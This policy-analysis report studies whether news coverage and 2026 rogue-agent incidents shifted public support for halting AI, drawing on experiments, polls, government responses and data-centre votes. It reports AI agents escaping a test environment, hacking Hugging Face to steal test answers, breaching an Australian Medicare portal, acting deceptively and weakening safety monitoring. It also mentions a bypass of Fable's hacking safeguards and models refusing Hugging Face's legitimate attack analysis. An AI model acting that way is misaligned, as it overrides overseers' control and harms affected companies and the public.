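Part of this gap comes from the questions. People who had just read about AI's electricity use were asked about AI and the environment, so a large change is unsurprising. Their expectations of AI's effect on humanity fell by less, 10.5 points, or about 5% of the scale. Many people also favoured regulation already, which left fewer to persuade. The control group averaged about 42 on the scale from −100 to 100.

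Brodeur and colleagues also varied whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, which made almost no difference. Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed and preregistered a broader test of the same question in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. They randomly varied the content and source of messages about racial bias, job automation and the social effects of chatbots and similar systems. Their outcomes include attitudes and "quasi-behavioral" measures, which could be better evidence of salience than opinion ratings are.

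### Can an article create support for a halt?

"Regulation" could mean anything from step 1 of the response scale upwards, so neither result shows a move towards drastic measures. The 2024 risk article did make people agree more, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. Taken literally, this requirement would stop new releases indefinitely, since nobody can foresee every problem, but respondents may have read it only as a call for care.

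An older experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), asked directly about a ban in a survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some read a sentence about AI making people safer and solving many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", and others read both sentences or neither. The researchers combined answers about developing AI, funding research and "banning artificial intelligence altogether" into one index of support for AI, from 0 to 4.

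Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant. Pictures of film villains such as Skynet had no clear effect on their own, but support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw them with the frightening sentence. Because the index combines three questions, it doesn't show how many people the frightening sentence persuaded to support a ban.

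The largest shift towards a halt comes from a much weaker study. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of threats to human survival, showed 300 Americans articles or videos about AI's dangers. It asked them before and after whether laboratories should pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The average share answering yes rose from 24% to 39%. Support for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not pause rose from 22% to 35%.

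The surveys had no control group, and participants answered the same question twice in one sitting, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. Each survey had only 50 people, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points for a percentage near 50%.

The recommendations in the articles and videos may matter more than how frightening the coverage was. "Yes" was highest, at 54%, after CNN and CNBC items in which the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus argued for a pause. It fell in the Fox News survey, which used material about a scientist's warning that AI might wipe out humanity and the White House's response to such concerns. The groups were so small that the contrast could be chance, but it is what one would expect if people learn about a remedy from coverage as well as the danger.

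An alarming text could also make a halt more attractive by reducing trust in the alternatives. Hou and colleagues gave 97 people excerpts on catastrophic risks from AI, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, participants viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Someone who doubts that safety tests work has little reason to be satisfied with a rule that requires them. But the researchers did not ask about such rules, and the excerpts made little or no difference to how much responsibility people assigned to users and developers.

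That experiment mainly tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes people's views. Some participants read that nobody understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording had little or no effect on their views. The content of a story seems to matter more, at least in the short run, although critics worry that journalists distort public opinion when they write about AI as if it were a person.

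### An actual incident against a warning

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in late July and mid-August. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious tested a script supporting AI safety rules on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

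In the first script, the reason given for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed speculative in July now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

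Distrust of the messengers may explain some of this, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Believing an account of something that has already happened requires less trust in an executive's predictions. This doesn't contradict Brodeur and colleagues, because the scientists and journalists in their experiment had no product to sell.

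The comparison between the rounds is still weak evidence about the incident itself. Engagious reported neither the number of participants nor a control group, and focus groups are usually small. It also changed other parts of the script. The second version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Either change could have made the rest of the message more persuasive, and so could differences between the July and August participants.

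Participants did not need the incident to persuade them to accept the proposed rules. In the first round, they supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies were government testing, incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws and more local control over data centres. They did not include a halt to AI development. The story of a rogue AI changed what people thought could happen, but the groups offer no evidence that it moved them from supporting gradual regulation to supporting drastic regulation.

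### The remedy each frame suggests

A frame makes some remedies seem more natural than others, but it rarely leads to only one. In American newspapers in 2020, articles could use the theme of public control of AI to justify either funding research for national security or banning government use of face recognition (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*).

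Engagious used a story about a rogue machine to argue for testing and a kill switch (step 2), although such a story most naturally supports a halt because it places the danger in AI itself. The CNN and CNBC guests used fears about AI to argue for a pause (step 4). Alarm about future machines also need not weaken support for narrower rules. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about AI's current harms.

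Stories about a careless company or a criminal user point to narrower remedies, such as fines for the company or criminal penalties for the user. Richards and colleagues report that after an advertisement used a deepfake of Tom Hanks, he described his face and voice as "intellectual property". That wording suggests a claim for damages more than a ban.

The frame of a race with China is the most awkward one for supporters of a halt, since a country that stops alone may fall behind. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, yet most of these men supported a binding international agreement. People can use the same frame to argue for building faster, denying China chips or signing a treaty. A treaty could include a moratorium that people would reject if it applied only to their own country.

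None of these studies compared all four frames for a single incident, so the link between frame and remedy is mostly inferred from which remedies are easy to argue for under each frame.

### What the news has emphasised

Stories about AI escaping human control were a small part of the coverage before 2026. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, that described negative effects of AI. About half (50.6%) covered risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks, a category that includes loss of control over AI. That share was higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%), so a lack of coverage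 probably doesn't explain why Engagious's conservatives were sceptical at first.

A language model sorted these articles into categories and often disagreed with human coders, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages, although the gap between existential risks and the two leading categories is large.

American journalists seem unusually cautious about AI, but they often write negatively about other subjects too. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to identify the lesson of each story from 12 news organisations. Lessons about caution were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles on AI than in those from China, India and the Middle East. The gap shrank to 5.0 points after the researchers adjusted for how negative the articles were. In North America, 33% of articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of articles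 on other subjects.

A frightening AI story competes for attention with a great deal of other bad news, and with good news about AI. Brewer and colleagues found that between March and October 2020, 55% of the coverage they examined presented AI as social progress and 33% presented it as a danger out of control.

All of these figures describe AI news in general. Reporting on AI incidents has received little analysis, according to the AI Incident Database. The database's archive holds from 1 to 58 articles per incident, but these counts are a poor measure of how much attention each incident got because they depend partly on how long volunteers search. One frequent contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped searching when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

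### Why the effects are probably smaller outside experiments

Participants in an experiment have to read the article. Hou and colleagues paid people $16.50 each, tested them on what they had read and excluded 85 of 900 responses for low scores. In the May 2024 experiment, researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page. Ordinary readers can skip a story or never see it, as most of the Engagious participants had with the Hugging Face incident.

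Most experiments also present only one side, whereas after a real incident people would hear from the company, its critics and politicians within days. In the 2020 experiment, people who read both the hopeful and the frightening sentence averaged 2.55, close to the 2.50 of those who read neither. The differences are too small to prove that the sentences cancelled out. Brewer and colleagues describe a "loudness hypothesis" that the frame that appears most often tends to have the most influence. If so, the balance of the coverage matters more than a single article.

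Researchers usually measure opinion within minutes of showing people a mock article. Attitudes to driverless cars mostly recovered within about a month of the fatal crash in Tempe, and a mock article is unlikely to affect opinion for longer than a real death did.

Later stories may also have less effect than early ones, because a public that has heard about AI risk for months may be harder to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% among people at a Harvard book talk. The change was smaller among those who already knew more about the subject. People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical of the public.

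A rough calculation shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose the 15-point rise in support for a pause in 2023 was entirely real, a third of the public saw similar material, and half of the effect lasted until the next poll:

15 × ⅓ × ½ = 2.5 points

The two fractions are only assumptions, but a change of 2.5 points is well below the roughly 4.7 points pollsters need to distinguish a shift between two ordinary polls from chance. Coverage could therefore affect demand for a halt without any pollster noticing.

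The small effects found in experiments might still add up after a major incident, because experiments test one article, whereas an incident can produce hundreds, which friends then discuss. The best field evidence comes from *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, in which researchers persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish articles on subjects the researchers had approved, on randomly chosen dates. Over the following week, national Twitter discussion of the broad policy area increased by a total of about 62.7% of one day's normal volume, or about 9% more than usual for the week. The experiment shows that even small outlets can affect what people talk about, but this is closer to salience than to support for any particular remedy.

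Non-experimental evidence on AI is harder to interpret. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares Swiss surveys from 2022 and 2023. Acceptance of AI fell and demand for human control rose during a period of heavy news coverage of chatbots' errors and biases. The researchers thought this coverage had probably played a major role but did not test whether it had, and many people were also trying chatbots themselves during that time.

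*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) used a more suitable design, surveying a Dutch sample repeatedly and linking the answers to an analysis of actual news coverage of ChatGPT. After an AI incident, the same method could show whether people who had seen more alarming coverage moved further towards supporting a halt.

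## Did the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 increase support for a halt?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into another company's computers. Some researchers had long expected an incident like this to bring regulation. The few polls that included the same question before and after the incident show no clear rise in unease about AI. Nobody seems to have asked about a halt both before and after, so a modest change in support for a halt could have gone unmeasured.

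### The warning-shot prediction

Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some AI security experts thought only a real incident, a "Three Mile Island for AI", would create enough public pressure to make policymakers act. Governments had often dismissed warnings about uncontrolled AI as hypothetical, and an actual case would remove that objection. When an incident is in the news, people also know that others have seen the same evidence, which makes it safer for a politician to propose strict rules.

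The comparison with Three Mile Island gives less reason to expect drastic regulation than it seems to. After that accident, most Americans supported a pause in building nuclear plants, but few wanted to close them all. An AI incident with the same effect would lead to a pause and stricter rules, but most of the industry would continue operating.

Some supporters of a pause on AI development doubted that an incident would achieve even this much. They argued in 2025 that a disaster works as a warning only if people already have some idea of why AI might be dangerous. If an AI system in charge of intensive-care machines killed patients in several hospitals, the first reports might blame a power cut at one hospital and a faulty software update at another. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and the next such story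 would shock them less. For an incident to have an effect, people would have to recognise it quickly as evidence of a danger they had heard of, and know what to do about that danger. These supporters therefore thought campaigners should explain the danger in advance instead of waiting for a disaster.

Critics replied that this argument applied only to a weak version of the prediction. In a more careful version, an incident is one of Kingdon's policy windows, which advocates can use only if they have proposals ready. Both camps want campaigners to prepare, but they disagree about how much an incident will change opinion when most of the public has had little preparation. The events of 2026 were a partial test of that question.

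### What the companies disclosed

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported an attack on its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an evaluation. They broke in to steal the answers to the test, although no person had told them to. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office said over 1,000 agents were involved and criticised OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover the breach, in the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

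Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged cases in which their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems, according to Sanders's office. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Later that month OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

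An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The Hugging Face incident meets most of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and the public and most policymakers learned of OpenAI's role at about the same time. But the harm fell on one technology company, and few people would have seen themselves as part of the affected community. The Medicare breach is harder to classify because months passed before the government heard of it. An incident can affect poll results only after it is disclosed, so a July survey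 of Australians would have missed any reaction to the Medicare breach, which had already happened.

### Polls that repeated a question

Four repeated questions cover at least part of the period.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 65%, 29 May–1 June | 63%, 25–27 July | −2 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March | 53%, September | −2 |
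| Government does too little about AI (Annenberg) | 65%, February–March | 68%, June–July | +3 |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, August 2026 | +11 |

YouGov's comparison is the closest in time. YouGov found 65% support around 1 June, and YouGov (2026) found 63% among 1,559 adult citizens within a week of OpenAI's disclosure. If both polls had a margin of error of 3.3 points, the true change could have been anything from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3, so a large, immediate jump is unlikely.

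Opinion may have moved in opposite directions among different political groups, which the overall figure would not show. Between the two polls, the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly rose from 59% to 65% among independents but fell from 71% to 68% among Democrats and from 66% to 56% among Republicans. Each group probably contained about 500 people, so a change would need to exceed roughly 8 points to be distinguishable from chance. Only the 10-point Republican fall does, but comparing three groups makes it more likely that at least one change will look significant by luck. If the Republican fall was real, it was the opposite of what the warning-shot prediction implies.

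YouGov's early May poll, in which 71% thought the pace of AI development was too fast, used a different question, so starting from it would make the fall look much bigger. Its three answers add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say they were unsure. In the poll around 1 June, about 12% gave none of the three answers. Excluding them raises that poll's 65% to 74%, and the same adjustment raises July's 63% to 71%. The difference in answer options could therefore explain the whole 8-point drop between early May and late July.

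Other organisations' polls are no better for measuring a trend, but their results are similar. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February, and AP-NORC published a figure of 64% in October.

The Quinnipiac comparison allows more time for an effect, since the September poll came out ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Quinnipiac describes the result as "little changed" since March. But the question was about people's day-to-day lives, and an attack on a company most people never deal with gives them little reason to expect more harm at home or at work. Someone could have become much more afraid of rogue AI without changing their answer.

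Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked directly about government. The 3-point rise it found is within sampling error, and interviewing began in June, so many respondents had probably answered before the disclosure.

Anger is the only measure that clearly rose, but Rutgers compared August 2026 with late 2024. The Grok scandal, the lawsuits over teenage suicides and many disputes about data centres all came in between. If anger grew steadily, it rose by about half a point a month, and the few weeks after the disclosure account for very little of the 11-point increase. It could equally have jumped in late July, and we can't tell which happened without a reading from the spring.

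Some evidence suggests that concern rose in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of 18–21 September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain. The British article followed a week of public warnings about AI, and several researchers at American AI companies had issued stark warnings earlier in the month. These warnings are a more likely cause than an incident from two months before. The two are hard to separate, though, because the people issuing warnings could cite reports of rogue agents.

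This is consistent with the flat results. People can come to see the risks as more serious without expecting more trouble in their own lives, and those who already thought AI was advancing too quickly had no stronger answer to choose.

### Support for a halt itself

The best available comparison of support for a halt is between two polls that asked different questions. In a Verasight poll from the summer of 2025, 67% favoured a temporary pause. In a Data for Progress poll from September 2026, 68% supported the Sanders–Casar proposal. Common Dreams reported that 25% opposed the proposal, and that 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans supported it.

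If the incidents had won over many new supporters, the second figure should have been noticeably higher, although the proposal's permanent ban on superintelligence may have reduced support and hidden a rise. The poll also came out the day after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, so even a higher figure would not have shown that the incidents were responsible.

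Quinnipiac's question would have been more useful because it also offered a slowdown, but there is no earlier figure to compare with its 30% for "stop". Repeating the question in the same words after the next incident would be a much better test than anything available for July. Two months of disclosures had not made a halt the more popular choice, though support for it may have been lower before them.

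### Why opinion may have changed so little

Many people probably never heard about the Hugging Face incident, like most participants in the Engagious focus groups. No national poll seems to have asked whether people had heard of it. This is a serious gap, because a flat poll result could mean that people were unmoved by the incident or that they didn't know about it. The alarm in the focus groups makes it more likely that they didn't know.

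That fits poorly with both the sceptics' explanation and the original prediction. The sceptics expected confusion about the cause, but OpenAI admitted responsibility within days and there was little dispute about what had happened. However, the Engagious participants heard a prepared account of the incident and why it mattered, which gave them a little of the education that the sceptics thought people needed.

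The incidents also lacked a visible victim, whereas bereaved parents gave the chatbot bills a human story. Attackers had broken into technology companies many times before, and no one died or needed rescue after the Hugging Face breach. The Medicare breach involved a health scheme that serves nearly all Australians, but the prime minister described its direct effects as minor.

High existing support for regulation can explain why people did not ask for more rules in general, but not why so few of them moved from wanting rules to wanting a halt. By early April, 48% of Americans already wanted much more regulation of AI and another 27% wanted somewhat more, according to YouGov (2026), so support for more regulation had little room to rise. Opinion about speed had more room to shift, since 22% in June said the pace was about right and others were undecided. When a survey also offered a slowdown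 or safety standards, support for a halt had the most room to grow.

The timing of the polls could have hidden a brief reaction. The July YouGov poll started four days after the disclosure, perhaps before many people had heard of it. Any alarm that followed might have faded by the September poll, as it mostly did after the Tempe crash.

The incidents also competed for attention with the United States' war with Iran and the approaching midterm elections. Within AI politics, data centres were the more prominent issue. They affected particular towns and electricity bills, while the Hugging Face incident took place on computers that few people had thought about.

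Some people may have discounted the story because it came from OpenAI. Kahn and Forlini note that many critics had accused AI companies of exaggerating their models' dangers to make the models look powerful, and that OpenAI's admission was also "a subtle brag". An accident usually embarrasses the company responsible, but this one may have made OpenAI's models look impressive as well as dangerous.

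Experts also disagreed about the remedy. Marius Hobbhahn, whose firm Apollo Research tests models for AI companies, took the incident as evidence that society does not know how to make powerful agents fully safe. Delangue wanted more open models that would help analyse such attacks without restrictions. American models had refused to help Hugging Face do this because the requests looked like hacking, so the company had turned to a Chinese model. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, thought governments were more likely to restrict open models. Other experts recommended better containment or new kinds of online credentials. A newspaper reader could accept that the incident was alarming and still not know whether to ask for more restrictions or fewer.

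The most convincing reasons for the flat polls seem to be that few people knew about the incidents and that the incidents had no victim. But greater awareness might have made people care more without shifting their support from gradual to drastic regulation.

### How governments responded

Officials reacted more than the public did, at least in what they proposed. Connor Leahy of Control AI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, told Kahn and Forlini that people he had spoken to in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". The table shows where the main responses fall on the response scale. It also includes a June restriction that predates OpenAI's disclosure.

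| Response | When | Legal force | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | June | Binding, for two weeks | 3 |
| Casar's call for testing and incident reports | July | Proposal | 1–2 |
| Bill on emergency shutdowns | July | Proposal | Would allow 3 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | Proposal | 4–5 |
| White House Accord | September | Voluntary | None |
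| Australian plans for a crackdown | Autumn | Not yet law | None yet |
| European Commission's inquiries | Autumn | Enforcement of existing law | 2, with power to impose 3 |

Greg Casar was one of the first members of Congress to react. In July he called the incident "extremely alarming" and asked for mandatory safety tests, disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. Six weeks later he and Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence permanently. Their announcement quoted messages the agents had sent each other during the incident, including "We should obey collective". Casar's proposals had moved from steps 1 and 2 to steps 4 and 5, the clearest shift towards drastic regulation by anyone involved.

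Sanders had wanted a halt of some kind before July. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a bill for a moratorium on data centres. More than 100 local communities had already enacted moratoriums, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office. The incident gave Sanders a stronger argument and may have encouraged a broader bill, but it did not create the demand for a halt. He acted much like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, who use events to advance proposals they already favour.

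*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described support for the bill as unclear.

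A month after the disclosure, leading Democrats thinking about the 2028 presidential election were avoiding Bernie Sanders's call for a pause on AI, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Midterm candidates had been quicker to support pauses on data centres, including Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan. They had a clear electoral reason, since 70% of voters in a Fox News poll opposed an AI data centre in their community. The electoral benefit of taking a position on AI as a whole was less certain. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought that either party would handle it better.

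Another bill would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a particular AI system after a loss of control. APN's *Что думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке* (2026), a Russian news report from three days after OpenAI's disclosure, says the bill had support from both parties. The conditions for an order included at least ten deaths, more than $100 million in economic damage or an attempt by the model to hide its shutdown mechanisms. The Hugging Face incident killed nobody, so it would have qualified only if it had met the damage or concealment condition. The bill appeared so soon after the disclosure that most of it had probably been drafted beforehand.

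The White House chose voluntary measures. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leading AI companies. In early December Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Mandatory audits would be at step 2 of the scale, but the accord is not on the scale because it imposes no legal duty.

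The accord is hard to attribute to the July incident. The warnings of early September came between the two, and the White House was already considering industry self-regulation before OpenAI's disclosure. Kahn and Forlini note that, the week before the disclosure, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a plan for a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The incident may have made an agreement more urgent without changing its basic form.

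European officials already had a law to use. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month. So far this is enforcement at step 2, although an order to withdraw a model would be step 3. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If so, the Commission could do little about the incidents that prompted its questions.

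Australia had the most direct grievance, because an agent had entered a government system and ministers did not learn of it for months. The delay resembles Cruise's failure to tell California regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian. But California could suspend Cruise's permit within days of deciding to act, whereas Australia was still planning its crackdown in November.

### The restriction on Anthropic's models in June

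The only drastic measure in the table that took effect came before the Hugging Face incident and had no visible link to public anger. In April, Anthropic introduced a model called Mythos, whose ability to find software weaknesses alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. Fable was a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. In early June, Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not authorise a mandatory licensing system.

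Later that week the government imposed export controls on both models because Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees. Officials lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help develop a common way of grading such failures. The controls stopped one firm's products, which is step 3.

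Few people would have noticed the episode. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which polled 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, around the time of the restriction, found that only 51% had heard of Anthropic's Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. The safeguard failure had no public victim and worried mainly specialists, yet it led to a harsher response than OpenAI's actual break-in did a month later.

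The government's legal powers explain part of the difference. It could already control exports, and Fable was a product that foreign hackers might use. The Hugging Face incident began during a test inside OpenAI, and Peter Wallich, who used to work for Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation doesn't cover models that companies use internally. Officials also had an obvious condition for ending the June restriction, which was for Anthropic to repair the safeguards and show that they worked. It would have been much harder to say what OpenAI had to prove before it could resume testing.

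Officials delayed the wide release of one of the models involved in the July incident, but this was before the public knew about the incident. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company made the model widely available on 9 July after talks about its safeguards. Hugging Face reported the attack a week later.

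## Can demand for a halt grow without an accident?

In 2026, American voters banned data centres in one town after another, although no single accident had prompted them and polls showed little reaction to that year's rogue-agent incidents. Demand for drastic measures can evidently grow without an accident, at least when people object to a continuing burden that they can see and refuse.

### Data centres and their neighbours

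Voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. The table combines the breakdown in Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), from the election reference site Ballotpedia, with details from Williams's *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (2026).

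| Result | Measures | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban approved | 5 | 3 |
| Partial ban approved | 12 | 3 |
| Six-month moratorium approved, all in Maine | 3 | 3 |
| Other restriction or statement of opposition approved | 7 | 2 or none |
| Proposal favourable to data centres defeated | 13 | None |
| Extra review of industrial projects rejected (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | None |

About half of the measures, 20 of 41, led to a ban or a moratorium. It is unclear which bans were full and which were partial. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five outright bans in Ohio, where Bonatesta counts three. Some of the other votes were only advisory, but voters can also stop a project by rejecting a proposal that favours it. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters voted against rezoning four sites that a developer needed.

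The complaints were mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), an organiser in Florida says people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Residents expect these problems to last as long as a data centre operates, so they have less reason to lose interest than people do after an accident. Residents also give up little under a local ban. They may lose jobs and tax revenue, but they can still use chatbots that run on computers elsewhere.

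The votes came after the Hugging Face incident, but opposition to data centers was already strong before it. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers by 10,321 votes to 1,362 (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). On 14 July, a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. It covers new sites that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026) and lasts up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Maine's legislature had passed a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Communities then turned to local ballot measures instead, according to MultiState.

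The best evidence that opinion moved comes from two surveys that asked the same question. In February and March, 49% of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). By June and July, 61% did, a rise of 11.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 16.6). Strong opposition grew from 31% to 44%. More than 1,200 people answered both surveys, and their own answers moved by about as much, so a change in who took part cannot explain the rise. The interviews ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure.

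Opinion of AI itself did not change in the same way. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42% in the first survey and 39% in the second, a difference within sampling error. Heavy users of AI were much less pessimistic about it than people who never used it, yet the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 60% of heavy users opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar called the revolt an "early tremor" of a much bigger upheaval over AI. He may be right, but these surveys suggest that people objected more to having a data centre nearby than to AI itself.

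Voters also acted on their concerns. In Piqua, Ohio, they removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a data centre for Meta. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is better evidence that the issue mattered to voters than an importance rating in an ordinary survey, although they could call several issues major and the question combined AI with data centres. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to data-centre permits in September but still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights.

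The 40 defeats overstate how hostile the whole country is. Citizens' initiatives produced more than half of the measures, and a town that is content with its data centre has little reason to hold a vote. But opposition extended beyond those towns. A Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites found 71% of Ohioans in favour of a temporary ban on new construction. Ohio already had about 125 local moratoria before election day (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*).

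A planning proposal has some of the effects that Birkland's theory attributes to an accident, without anyone being hurt. It affects a particular place, involves a named company, and forces officials to decide by a certain date. In Monterey Park the argument centred on one proposed building, and in Trenton, Ohio, on an 18-building Amazon project.

### Concern after ChatGPT

General unease about AI also rose sharply without an accident. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life.

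| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change came between 2022 and 2023. Pew ran its 2022 survey about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, before most people had tried the chatbot. Millions had tried it by the next survey, in the summer of 2023.

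The timing makes ChatGPT a likely cause but does not prove it. In the same eight months, OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, prominent researchers warned of human extinction, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. The whole country lived through these events together, so there is no comparison group of Americans who missed ChatGPT's release. News coverage and fear for jobs are also at least as plausible a source of worry as using the product. In Annenberg's June–July survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Some of that gap must come from people avoiding a technology they already dislike, but it still counts against the idea that using chatbots alarms people.

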